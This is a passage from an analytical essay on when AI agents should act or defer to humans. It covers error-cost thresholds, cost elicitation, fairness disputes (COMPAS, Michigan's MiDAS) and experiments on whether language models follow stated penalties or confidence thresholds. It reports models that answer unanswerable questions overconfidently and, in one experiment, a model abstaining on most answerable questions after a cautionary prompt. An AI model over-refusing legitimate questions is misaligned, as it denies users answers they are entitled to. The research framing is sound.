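The new-account example suggests a more flexible approach, which is to estimate the agent's error rate, r(x), and the cost of an error, L(x), as separate functions of the case x. The agent acts when r(x) × L(x) is below D. The shop can estimate r(x) from its many ordinary errors, and L(x) from other information, such as the order amount, what the agent's tools permit and what has happened to other shops.

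The usual objection is that the estimate of L(x) is still least reliable where it matters most. Suppose the shop fits a Pareto distribution to 1,000 losses, with a true exponent of 1.1 and a smallest loss of 50 dollars. The standard error of the estimated exponent is about 0.035, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 1.03 to 1.17. Even if the losses follow a Pareto distribution exactly, that interval puts the average loss between roughly 350 and 1,600 dollars, and the cutoff between 0.014 and 0.003. If all 1,000 recorded losses are 100 dollars, no curve fitted to them will predict a loss of 10 million dollars.

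For catastrophes, knowing how the payment system could fail is more useful than having a longer list of ordinary losses. The frequency and severity of errors may also be linked. Fraudsters try harder to deceive an agent when more money is at stake, so an r(x) learned mostly from small orders can be too low for large ones.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If losses can be large enough, comparing expected costs seems to make an agent useless, because it would have to defer everything. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10 billion dollars has an expected cost of 10 dollars, twice the cost of a deferral. Nobody can rule out such a chance for any refund, and one can always imagine a larger disaster.

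Philosophers have found this problem hard to escape. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormously better. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis illustrates timidity with somebody who runs out of toilet paper because a car might hit them on the way to the shops, and recklessness with somebody who borrows from a loan shark to pay for a party in the hope of winning the lottery.

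Capping the loss is a way of accepting timidity. If the cap is $10 million, an agent counts a $10 billion loss as equal to a $10 million loss, so it would rather take a 0.9-in-a-million chance of the larger loss than a one-in-a-million chance of the smaller one. This preference is strange, but the agent can still do some work, and nobody can stop it by describing an even larger disaster.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a different reply, which is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. One difficulty is a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the probability of a reward and greatly raises its size. Each trade seems sensible, but together they lead to a minute chance of an enormous reward. To block this, *Some thoughts on fanaticism* also treats the small changes in probability as below the threshold and ignores them.

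Repetition is the greater danger for an agent. If it makes a million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and ignores the risk each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent. A threshold for negligible probabilities should therefore apply to the combined risk from everything the agent and its copies will do while the policy is in force.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. That may be good advice for a person facing one strange choice, but an agent that handles thousands of requests a day needs a rule for such cases in advance. Its designer would still have to choose a cap, a ban or a probability threshold.

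Deferring also carries tiny risks, which the objection leaves out. Suppose the clerk errs on 2 percent of requests, the clerk's errors are as likely to be catastrophic as the agent's, and the handover and the clerk's time cost 3 dollars. The agent should then defer when r(x) is above 3/1,100 + 0.02, or about 0.023. That is five times the cutoff of 0.0045 for a clerk who never causes a catastrophe. As the average loss grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and the cutoff approaches 0.02, the clerk's own error rate. The agent should therefore settle the requests on which it is less likely than the clerk to cause the worst outcome, however bad that outcome is.

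## How are error costs elicited, and who may contest them?

A designer can look up what a clerk is paid to review deferred cases, but has to ask people how bad a missed tumour or a false accusation of fraud would be. Their answers depend a good deal on how the designer phrases the question. They also depend on who answers, because the person who saves money when fewer cases are deferred is often not the person whom an error hurts.

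### Asking for a number

The simplest way to elicit error costs is to ask how many needless deferrals someone would accept to prevent one error. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist deciding which men with a suspicious blood test should have a prostate biopsy. The urologist would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. Nine of those ten are unnecessary, so the urologist considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy and should recommend a biopsy when the risk of cancer is at least 10 percent.

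If a manager says that catching one wrong refund is worth n needless reviews, the cutoff for the probability of error is 1/(n + 1). It is easy to use 1/n by mistake, but Chow's rule assigns the cost D to every deferral, including the one that catches the wrong refund. With n = 19, the mistake hardly matters, because the correct cutoff is 0.05 and the wrong one is about 0.053. With n = 1, the correct cutoff is 0.5, but the wrong formula gives 1 and the agent never defers.

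Vickers and Elkin approached the question from the other side in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the threshold probability, the risk of disease at which a patient would opt for treatment, and infer from it how the patient weighs the two kinds of error. To find the threshold, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine one patient with a 2 percent risk, whom nobody would biopsy, and another with a 98 percent risk, whom everybody would. They then move the two figures towards each other until the doctor is no longer sure. For a threshold p, the net benefit of a test on N patients is

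true positives/N − (false positives/N) × p/(1 − p),

and a decision curve plots this for a range of thresholds.

In the 2016 example, 25 of 100 men have high-grade cancer, and a new blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. At a threshold of 10 percent, the net benefit is 16.7 cancers per 100 men if every man has a biopsy and 16.4 if only men with a positive marker do. At 20 percent, the figures are 6.3 and 9.5. The net benefit curves cross at about 11 percent, so a doctor deciding whether to use the marker only needs to say whether the threshold is above or below 11 percent. This makes the method convenient, because few people can give an exact threshold but many can rule out most of the range.

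Its weakness is that people tend to justify a threshold by what they already do. The urologist in the example rules out thresholds below 5 percent because about 5 percent of 70-year-olds have high-grade cancer and doctors don't biopsy nearly every 70-year-old. If doctors currently do too few biopsies, a threshold based on their habits will be too high. The urologist's other reason, that the risk of cancer should exceed the 4 percent risk of infection, is better.

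Doctors also differ in their treatment thresholds, and many are bad at estimating a patient's risk numerically. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* avoids asking for these estimates by inferring each doctor's threshold from treatment recommendations for simulated patients with high eye pressure. The doctors were most likely to start recommending treatment at about the risk that experts advise, but some recommended it for most of the patients and others for almost none, so a designer who asks only one doctor may get a threshold that other doctors would not use.

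### Very large answers

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two scans for bowel cancer. The enhanced scan found one more cancer per 5,000 people but raised more false alarms, each of which led to a needless colonoscopy, an examination of the inside of the bowel. The questions varied the number of false alarms to find how many each participant would accept. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms for one extra cancer found. The median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number offered, so the patients' true median may be higher. A quarter of the participants would not trade false alarms against cancers at any rate.

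The median patient accepted 4,250 needless colonoscopies to find one more cancer. The participants had learned that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about one case in 500, so this meant accepting eight or nine perforations. Anyone who really accepts that many needless colonoscopies should also prefer giving everybody a colonoscopy to using the scan. Among 5,000 people, ten of whom have cancer, the standard scan finds 8.5 cancers on average and raises about 250 false alarms. If everybody had a colonoscopy instead, and it missed nothing, doctors would find the other 1.5 cancers and perform about 4,740 more needless examinations. That is 3,160 per additional cancer, fewer than the 4,250 the median patient accepted.

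About a third of the patients who at first refused to trade agreed to after a slide restated the harms, which suggests that many had been thinking mainly about the cancer. Kerlikowske and Ernster (2000), in *Women should be fully informed of the potential benefits and harms*, similarly object that a survey in which women seemed very tolerant of false alarms in breast screening had not described the harm a false alarm can do. The size of that harm is disputed. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites two European studies that found psychological effects three years after a false alarm, and an American one that found the added anxiety had gone within a year.

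### Choosing between whole classifiers

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proposes showing people two classifiers at a time and asking which they prefer. Suppose that over 1,000 refund requests, agent A makes two more errors than agent B but defers 20 fewer. A manager who prefers B thinks that avoiding an error is worth more than ten deferrals. The next pair might differ by one error and 32 deferrals. If L/D, the number of deferrals one error is worth, lies between 1 and 100, and each question tests the geometric mean of the remaining range's endpoints, five consistent answers leave a range whose top is about 15 percent above its bottom.

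*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) reports a trial with ten people. For one person, the elicited formula was 0.875 × true positives + 0.125 × true negatives, which makes a missed positive count seven times as much as a false alarm. The weight on true negatives, 0.125, is also the threshold probability. For another person, the ratio was about 2 to 1. Each person then made fifteen more choices, and for nine of the ten people, the formula predicted more than 85 percent of those choices.

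That result is less impressive than it sounds because many of the test choices were easy to predict. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), a thesis on the same method, reports that the test questions paired results drawn at random from a small region. In many such pairs, one classifier is better on both types of error, or so much better on one that any sensible formula prefers it. If a person's true ratio is 7 to 1, plain accuracy, which treats both errors alike and requires no questions, would predict about 80 percent of their choices. The person with the 7-to-1 formula above made 13 of the 15 predicted choices (87 percent), one more than plain accuracy would be expected to get. The 2020 paper leaves the comparison with a baseline to future work.

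The thesis also mentions comparing only one component at a time, such as true positives. Someone who does that will always choose the classifier that finds more cases, so the search will end at the top of its range, whatever they would have thought about the false alarms. Half of the ten participants had no knowledge of healthcare, and all were aged 25 to 28.

### UtilityBench

People can also compare individual cases by severity. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models as the judges. Its collection contains 15,000 test questions. Half have checkable answers and come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline to answer because they have false premises or missing information.

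The method is best-worst scaling. A judge sees four questions and picks the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming an ordinary adult relies on the answer. These two picks settle five of the six pairwise comparisons among the questions. Two models judged each of 18,750 such sets. If they disagreed, a third model judged the set, and if there was still no majority, two more did.

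To turn these choices into numbers, Lei and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each question i a score ηᵢ such that judges rate i as worse than j with probability

exp(ηᵢ)/(exp(ηᵢ) + exp(ηⱼ)).

The cost of an error on question i is then

Lᵢ = 2 × exp(ηᵢ − median of all η).

The median cost is 2 by construction, the mean is 5.1, and the range runs from 0.07 to 105.

A correct answer earns one point, and so does declining a question that has no answer. A wrong answer loses Lᵢ points. A needless refusal loses C points, where C is 2 in the main tests. For a question that has an answer, a model should therefore answer when its probability of being right is at least

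(Lᵢ − C)/(1 + Lᵢ).

This is the cutoff (V + D)/(V + L) from Chow's rule with a value for correct actions, rewritten as a confidence threshold with V = 1 and D = C. The threshold is 0.97 for the most severe question and 0.51 for one of average cost. It is zero at the median cost, so a model should answer questions in the lower half of the cost scale however unsure it is. But a model can't be certain that a question has an answer. If it assigns probability u to there being no answer, the threshold for a question of median cost rises from zero to u.

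Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, instructing them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. The main measure, UtilityAUC, ranks a model's responses by confidence, replaces the least confident ones with refusals, and averages the points over every possible number of replacements. It runs from 0 (the worst possible system) to 1 (the best). In the main test, the only sign of confidence was whether the model had answered or refused.

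| Model | UtilityAUC | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 62% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.820 | 61% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | 72% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70% | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.773 | 67% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.768 | 68% | 85% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.765 | 63% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.757 | 61% | 88% |
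| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.753 | 56% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.751 | 55% | 87% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.748 | 60% | 82% |
| GLM-5 | 0.743 | 59% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.727 | 58% | 86% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 0.719 | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.717 | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.699 | 61% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.668 | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 60% | 59% |

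GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most correct answers but ranked fourteenth. One question said little more than that a woman's hands trembled. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended propranolol, while Gemini 3.6 Flash replied that it could not answer. Lei and colleagues conclude that skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to answer. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. With reasoning mode on, MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60 to 74 percent, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82 to 58 percent, and its UtilityAUC fell to 0.691.

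It is less clear how much of this has to do with severity. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. In the table, UtilityAUC has a rank correlation of about 0.76 with the share of unanswerable questions a model declines, but only about 0.18 with the share of answerable questions it answers correctly. The ranking seems to depend mostly on how readily a model refuses, in a test where half of the questions call for a refusal. The order could be quite different at a refund desk, where nearly every request has a right answer. The ranking also depends on C. It changed little for values between 0.5 and 4, noticeably from 8 and substantially from 16.

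### From a ranking to a cost

To check the models' judgments, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students compare 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The students' ranking of which errors are worse had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. The two rankings also agreed within groups of questions from the same source, so the agreement did not come only from both placing medicine above trivia.

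But a rank correlation doesn't measure how much worse one error is than another. If the ratio of every cost in *UtilityBench* to the median were squared, the costs would keep their order, so the correlation would still be 0.71, but the highest cost would rise from 105 to about 5,500 and its confidence threshold from 0.97 to 0.9995. Taking the square root of each ratio instead would lower the highest cost to 14.5 and its threshold to 0.81.

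The Bradley–Terry model's ratios are ratios of votes. If judges rate one error as worse than another nine times out of ten, the model treats it as nine times as costly. But judges agree when a difference is easy to see, even if it is small. If one error loses 100 dollars and another loses 101, every judge who compares the amounts will rate the second as worse, and the estimated ratio will grow with the number of judges, although the true ratio is 1.01.

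Lei and colleagues also chose the median of 2, taking it from research on monetary gambles, in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. They acknowledge that the comparisons can't determine the unit and that real costs vary with the user and the setting. If they had set the median at 4 and left C at 2, a model would need 40 percent confidence to answer a median question instead of none. A designer using such a scale for real decisions should therefore fix at least two points on it from outside, for example one error whose cost in money is known and one whose cost a court has assessed, and check whether the costs in between look right.

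### When three parties disagree

Suppose a benefits agency has an agent that can either stop a payment itself or pass the case to a caseworker. The agent's risks are spread like the refund agent's, from 0 to 0.20. The finance ministry thinks a wrongly stopped payment is 10 times as bad as a deferral, the caseworkers think 20 times, and the claimants 100 times. The table shows four ways of combining these ratios. The last three columns give the cost per case as each party would calculate it, where 1 is the cost of deferring every case.

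| Method | Cutoff | Coverage | Ministry | Caseworkers | Claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the cutoffs | 0.053 | 27% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.44 |
| Median | 0.05 | 25% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Average the ratios | 0.023 | 12% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Veto (lowest cutoff) | 0.01 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Only the veto gives a system that all three prefer to having no agent, and it leaves the agent with hardly anything to do.

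The defensible method depends on what the parties disagree about. If they disagree about a fact, such as how often a stopped payment leads to an eviction, the three ratios are rival estimates of one quantity, and the agency should average them for the same reason it should average over possible costs when unsure. If each figure is that party's own loss from the same error, the losses add up. L/D is then 130 and the cutoff is below 0.008, lower than any of the three parties would have asked for.

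If the parties disagree about values, an advantage of the median over an average is that nobody can pull it closer to their own view by exaggerating. When the agency averages ratios, claimants who want a cutoff of 0.01 can get it by reporting a ratio of 270 instead of 100. When it averages cutoffs, exaggeration helps the other side, and a ministry that asks for a cutoff of 1 raises the average to 0.35.

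But the median gives every party equal weight, regardless of who is harmed. Here two of the three parties lose nothing when the agent wrongly stops a payment, and they outvote the third. Giving the claimants a veto would overcorrect, because they bear the errors but don't pay the caseworkers, and so have no reason to accept any error at all. A ministry that bears only the cost of review likewise has no reason to defer, so neither can offer a useful ratio. It is better to take L from the people who bear the errors and D from the people who pay for the deferrals, and to have somebody independent check both, since each side has a reason to overstate its own figure. D should also include the harm to honest claimants who have to wait for a caseworker. If the agency had to pay L in compensation for every error, it would be in its own interest to choose the right cutoff.

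Vickers and colleagues argue that patients need not take part in setting the range of thresholds for a study, because a doctor who knows patients can allow for their differences. The bowel scans suggest some caution. The middle half of the professionals accepted between 750 and 2,250 false alarms per extra cancer, while three-quarters of the patients accepted 2,750 or more. A range based on the typical professional would have left most patients out. (The professionals may still have understood the harms better.)

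### Two public disputes

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the black defendants and 23 percent of the white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that the higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants with that label, 37 percent of those who were black and 41 percent of those who were white did not reoffend.

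Both sets of figures are correct. ProPublica measured the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flagged, which corresponds to the type I error rate. Northpointe measured the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, which corresponds to selective risk. An imperfect score generally can't equalise both kinds of error and the reliability of the label across groups that reoffend at different rates. Neither measure includes how much worse it is to jail somebody who would not have reoffended than to release somebody who will, although the threshold for "higher risk" depends on that.

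The second case is closer to the benefits agency. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency saved on staff reviews by letting a program called MiDAS decide some fraud cases without human involvement. Claimants bore the cost of its errors, because anyone it found guilty had to repay their benefits with penalties of up to four times the amount. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and concluded that about 93 percent were wrong. At that error rate, the program would break even with staff review only if a review cost 93 percent as much as a false finding of fraud.

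### What the law lets people contest

The claimants in Michigan sued because the state had taken their money without proper notice or a chance to be heard, and in 2022 the state's supreme court allowed them to seek damages. American courts decide how much of a hearing is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the administrative burden. These are close to L, r(x) and D. A claimant can argue in court that the harm is too great, or the risk too high, for the state to avoid the burden of a review. But the test doesn't assign numbers to these factors, and it concerns the procedure for a whole class of cases rather than a single cutoff.

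European law gives people rights over their own case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision permissible, the person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. If a caseworker really does decide the deferred cases, the cutoff also determines who has rights under Article 22, because only the agent's cases qualify.

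The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the decision's main elements. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy, but in the instructions to the organisation that uses the system. None of these articles mentions the relative cost of errors or gives an affected person an express right to challenge it, so a person can win their own case without changing the threshold.

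### Attacking a cost and attacking a rate

Publishing an error cost makes it easier to contest. If the agency publishes that it counts a wrongly stopped payment as ten deferrals at 50 dollars each, or 500 dollars, a claimant can reply that the rent alone was 900 dollars. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* helps its readers raise such objections by explaining that a threshold of 0.05 for sending a sample to an expert treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while a threshold of 0.30 treats it as 2.3 times as bad. A pathologist who finds the 2.3 ratio absurd can say so without knowing any statistics.

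"At most 5 percent errors" sounds like a technical standard, so critics can easily overlook the cost ratio it implies. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* points out that the area under the ROC curve also has a built-in ratio. Kalai and colleagues expect that if the instructions for a language model test didn't state the penalty, developers would find it hard to agree on the right thresholds. They also expect that students would complain about an exam graded that way.

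An advantage of error rates is that outsiders can check them. Anyone with access to a sample of decisions can count the wrong ones, but no audit can establish that an error is as costly as 100 deferrals. The finding that 93 percent of the decisions were wrong discredited the Michigan program without any estimate of cost.

Defenders of target rates can also reply that people who would never agree on costs often agree on a tolerable rate. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a survey that offers some evidence for this. More than 60 percent of participants would accept a 20 percent rate of false alarms for a 3 percent chance of detecting a cancer, which is six or seven false alarms per cancer. A woman who would accept 10 and a woman who would accept 500 can both agree to this rate, even if they disagree about costs.

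Such an agreement is useful, but only for the mix of cases the parties had in mind. Suppose the ministry, the caseworkers and the claimants agree on a target error rate of 2.5 percent. With the original mix, this gives a cutoff of 0.05, which corresponds to the cost ratio of 20 that the caseworkers wanted. If half of the cases then become error-free, the same target gives a cutoff of about 0.13 and an implied ratio of 7.8, lower than even the ministry asked for. All three parties would now object to the threshold, even though the agency still meets the agreed error rate. The agreement should also state the highest cutoff the parties will accept, so that they have to meet again when the system reaches it.

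## Do language models follow a stated cost or target?

Once the parties have agreed on an error cost or a target error rate, the easiest way to make the agent act on it is to write the number in the prompt, the instructions that a language model receives. Kalai and colleagues proposed this for tests but left open whether existing models adjust to the number. Later experiments had conflicting results, and differences in the wording of the prompt may explain much of the disagreement.

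### A penalty in the prompt

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models from 2025 with a framework called RiskEval. Under the scoring rule stated in the prompt, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing, with λ set as high as 100. By the penalty formula, a model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91 percent for a penalty of 10 and 99 percent for 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic).

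Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. The stable confidence is reasonable, since a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right, but the models didn't act on that confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini made the choice implied by its stated confidence on only 26 percent of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A second version of the prompt, which told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

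Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' own decisions about when to abstain with an outside rule, which kept an answer if the model's stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ) and otherwise counted the question as an abstention. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, with each score divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. At a penalty of 10, a score of −0.537 means an average loss of 5.9 points per question.

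| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
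| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The outside rule raised every model's score, but all the scores stayed below zero, the score for never answering. With calibrated confidence, the rule could not lose points on average, because it would keep an answer only when the expected gain was at least zero. The losses therefore come from overconfidence. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 50 percentage points on average. GPT-5-nano probably came closest to zero because its stated confidence was so low that the rule discarded nearly all its answers.

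On GPQA Diamond, where the models were better calibrated, the rule brought three of their scores just above zero, the best being 0.007. On GSM8K, it slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, because the model's stated confidence averaged 81 percent even though its answers were nearly always right. An operator who uses such a rule should first use a sample of checked answers to correct the stated confidence, as the refund shop had to do when its agent reported half the true risk.

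### A threshold in the prompt

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) got a much clearer response by stating the confidence threshold itself. They gave models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. The prompt told the model to choose an answer, privately estimate how likely it was to be correct, and give the answer only if the estimate was above T percent. Otherwise the model was to reply "5", which meant asking an all-knowing adviser. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

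GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose, and the answers it did give became more accurate. But it didn't apply the threshold exactly. To measure its confidence independently, Kumaran and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to the four options when it could not abstain, adjusted to match how often it was right. In the statistical model they fitted, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when

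T ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80 percent, this gives a T of about 46. GPT-4o therefore abstained about half the time on such questions even though the prompt told it to answer anything above 46 percent. An operator who wanted a cutoff at 80 percent confidence would have to write "46" in the prompt. By the same formula, writing "80" would move the cutoff to about 99 percent.

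GPT-4o also lacks a sharp cutoff for abstaining. When T is 31 points above the value at which it abstains half the time, its chance of abstaining is still only 73 percent. It can therefore answer one question and abstain on another with the same confidence, which wastes some of the information in the confidence estimate.

The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions at thresholds below 80 percent, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of questions at a threshold of 100 percent. Their main experiment used the paraphrase that raised Gemma's abstention rate at that threshold to 100 percent.

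They also showed that low confidence causes Gemma to abstain. They measured how Gemma's internal activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted this difference while it worked on new questions. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained on 66.5 percent of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7 percent when pushed towards high confidence. The accuracy of its answers changed much less, from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. Gemma acts on its confidence, but its confidence poorly predicts whether it is right, so even following a threshold perfectly would not prevent many of its errors.

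### Why the results differ

The RiskEval prompt gives only the penalty, such as "−10 for a wrong answer", so the model has to calculate that it should answer only if it is at least 91 percent sure. Kumaran and colleagues stated the percentage and told the model to compare its confidence with it. The RiskEval prompt also includes the phrase "best answer", which the model may treat as an instruction to answer regardless of the scoring. Abstaining scores zero in RiskEval but brings expert help in the other experiment.

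A prompt's wording can matter more than the stated threshold. In an earlier stage of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o no threshold, only a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, although all of them had a correct answer. Its accuracy on the rest was 69 percent, compared with 64 percent when it had to answer every question.

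The choice of models and prompts also favoured a positive result. Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions in that earlier stage, and they picked Gemma's prompt because it produced abstentions. Their experiment is good evidence that a prompt can control abstention in some models, but RiskEval is better evidence of what happens when someone just writes the penalty into the instructions.

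Differences between the models probably explain less, since both experiments included versions of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next. But the questions also differed in difficulty and format, so we can't tell from these two experiments which difference matters most. A direct test would be to give the same models the same questions twice, once with a penalty of 9 and once with a threshold of 90 percent. The two instructions should lead to the same decisions.

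Neither experiment includes the newest models. *UtilityBench* tested more recent ones, but its instructions stated no cost or threshold, so its results don't show whether these models would abstain more if errors had a higher cost.

### How a model comes to answer anyway

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten small open models to see why they answer unanswerable questions, such as a question about a passage that doesn't contain the information. Just before a model starts its reply, it gives every possible first word a score. They took the highest score of any word that doesn't typically begin a refusal and subtracted the highest score of any word that does, such as "Unfortunately". The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions to decline. On average, though, the difference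 still favoured answering for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced this decision to a small set of components, typically about 5 percent of those in the model. A model processes a question in layers, one after another. The components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. This could be one reason a penalty in the prompt has so little effect. However, the study didn't test penalties, and it covered only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones.

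Multiplying the output of the models' abstaining components by three reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. A stricter cutoff involves the same trade-off. In eight of the ten models, a factor of 100 worked less well than a factor of three, and the benefit almost disappeared.

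Nguyen and colleagues did better on both kinds of error by training a separate, small classifier on the same components and setting its threshold on held-out questions. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81.4 percent of questions, compared with 69.2 percent for the models' own preference, and declined 12.7 percent of the answerable questions. A better threshold explains only part of the gain, because the classifier also ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones more reliably. The method requires labelled questions and access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models don't have.

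### Training a model to follow a target

Developers can also train a model to follow a number in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tried this with Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). Each training question came with a target p and a penalty of p/(1 − p) points for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The model should have learned to use p as its confidence threshold, but it behaved almost identically at every target. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many targets together.

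*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure and found a more specific cause in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and calculates an "advantage" for each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

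Suppose that six of eight responses are correct and two are wrong. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the average reward is 0.5, so the correct responses are 0.5 above the average and the wrong ones 1.5 below it. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and these differences grow to 2.5 and 7.5. But the standard deviation grows by the same factor, from 0.87 to 4.33. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of 0.58 and −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty doesn't change what the model learns.

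The same thing happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the responses gets the higher one, the advantages are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)),

and the target p appears in neither. A group in which all responses get the same reward has advantages of zero. The size of the penalty has an effect only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

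Their own method, RLEC, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. This restores the effect of the penalty but creates a new problem, because p/(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. At a target of 0.99 a wrong answer would lose 99 points, and a few such questions could outweigh all the others. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward for a question with target p by

(1 − p)ᵇ.

Because this scales the gain and the loss equally, answering still raises the expected score exactly when the probability of being right is above p. When b is 1, a correct answer gains 1 − p points and a wrong one loses p, so no penalty exceeds one point.

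RLEC raises b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. When He and colleagues kept b at 0, the model soon learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. When they kept b at 1, the model hardly learned to distinguish the targets.

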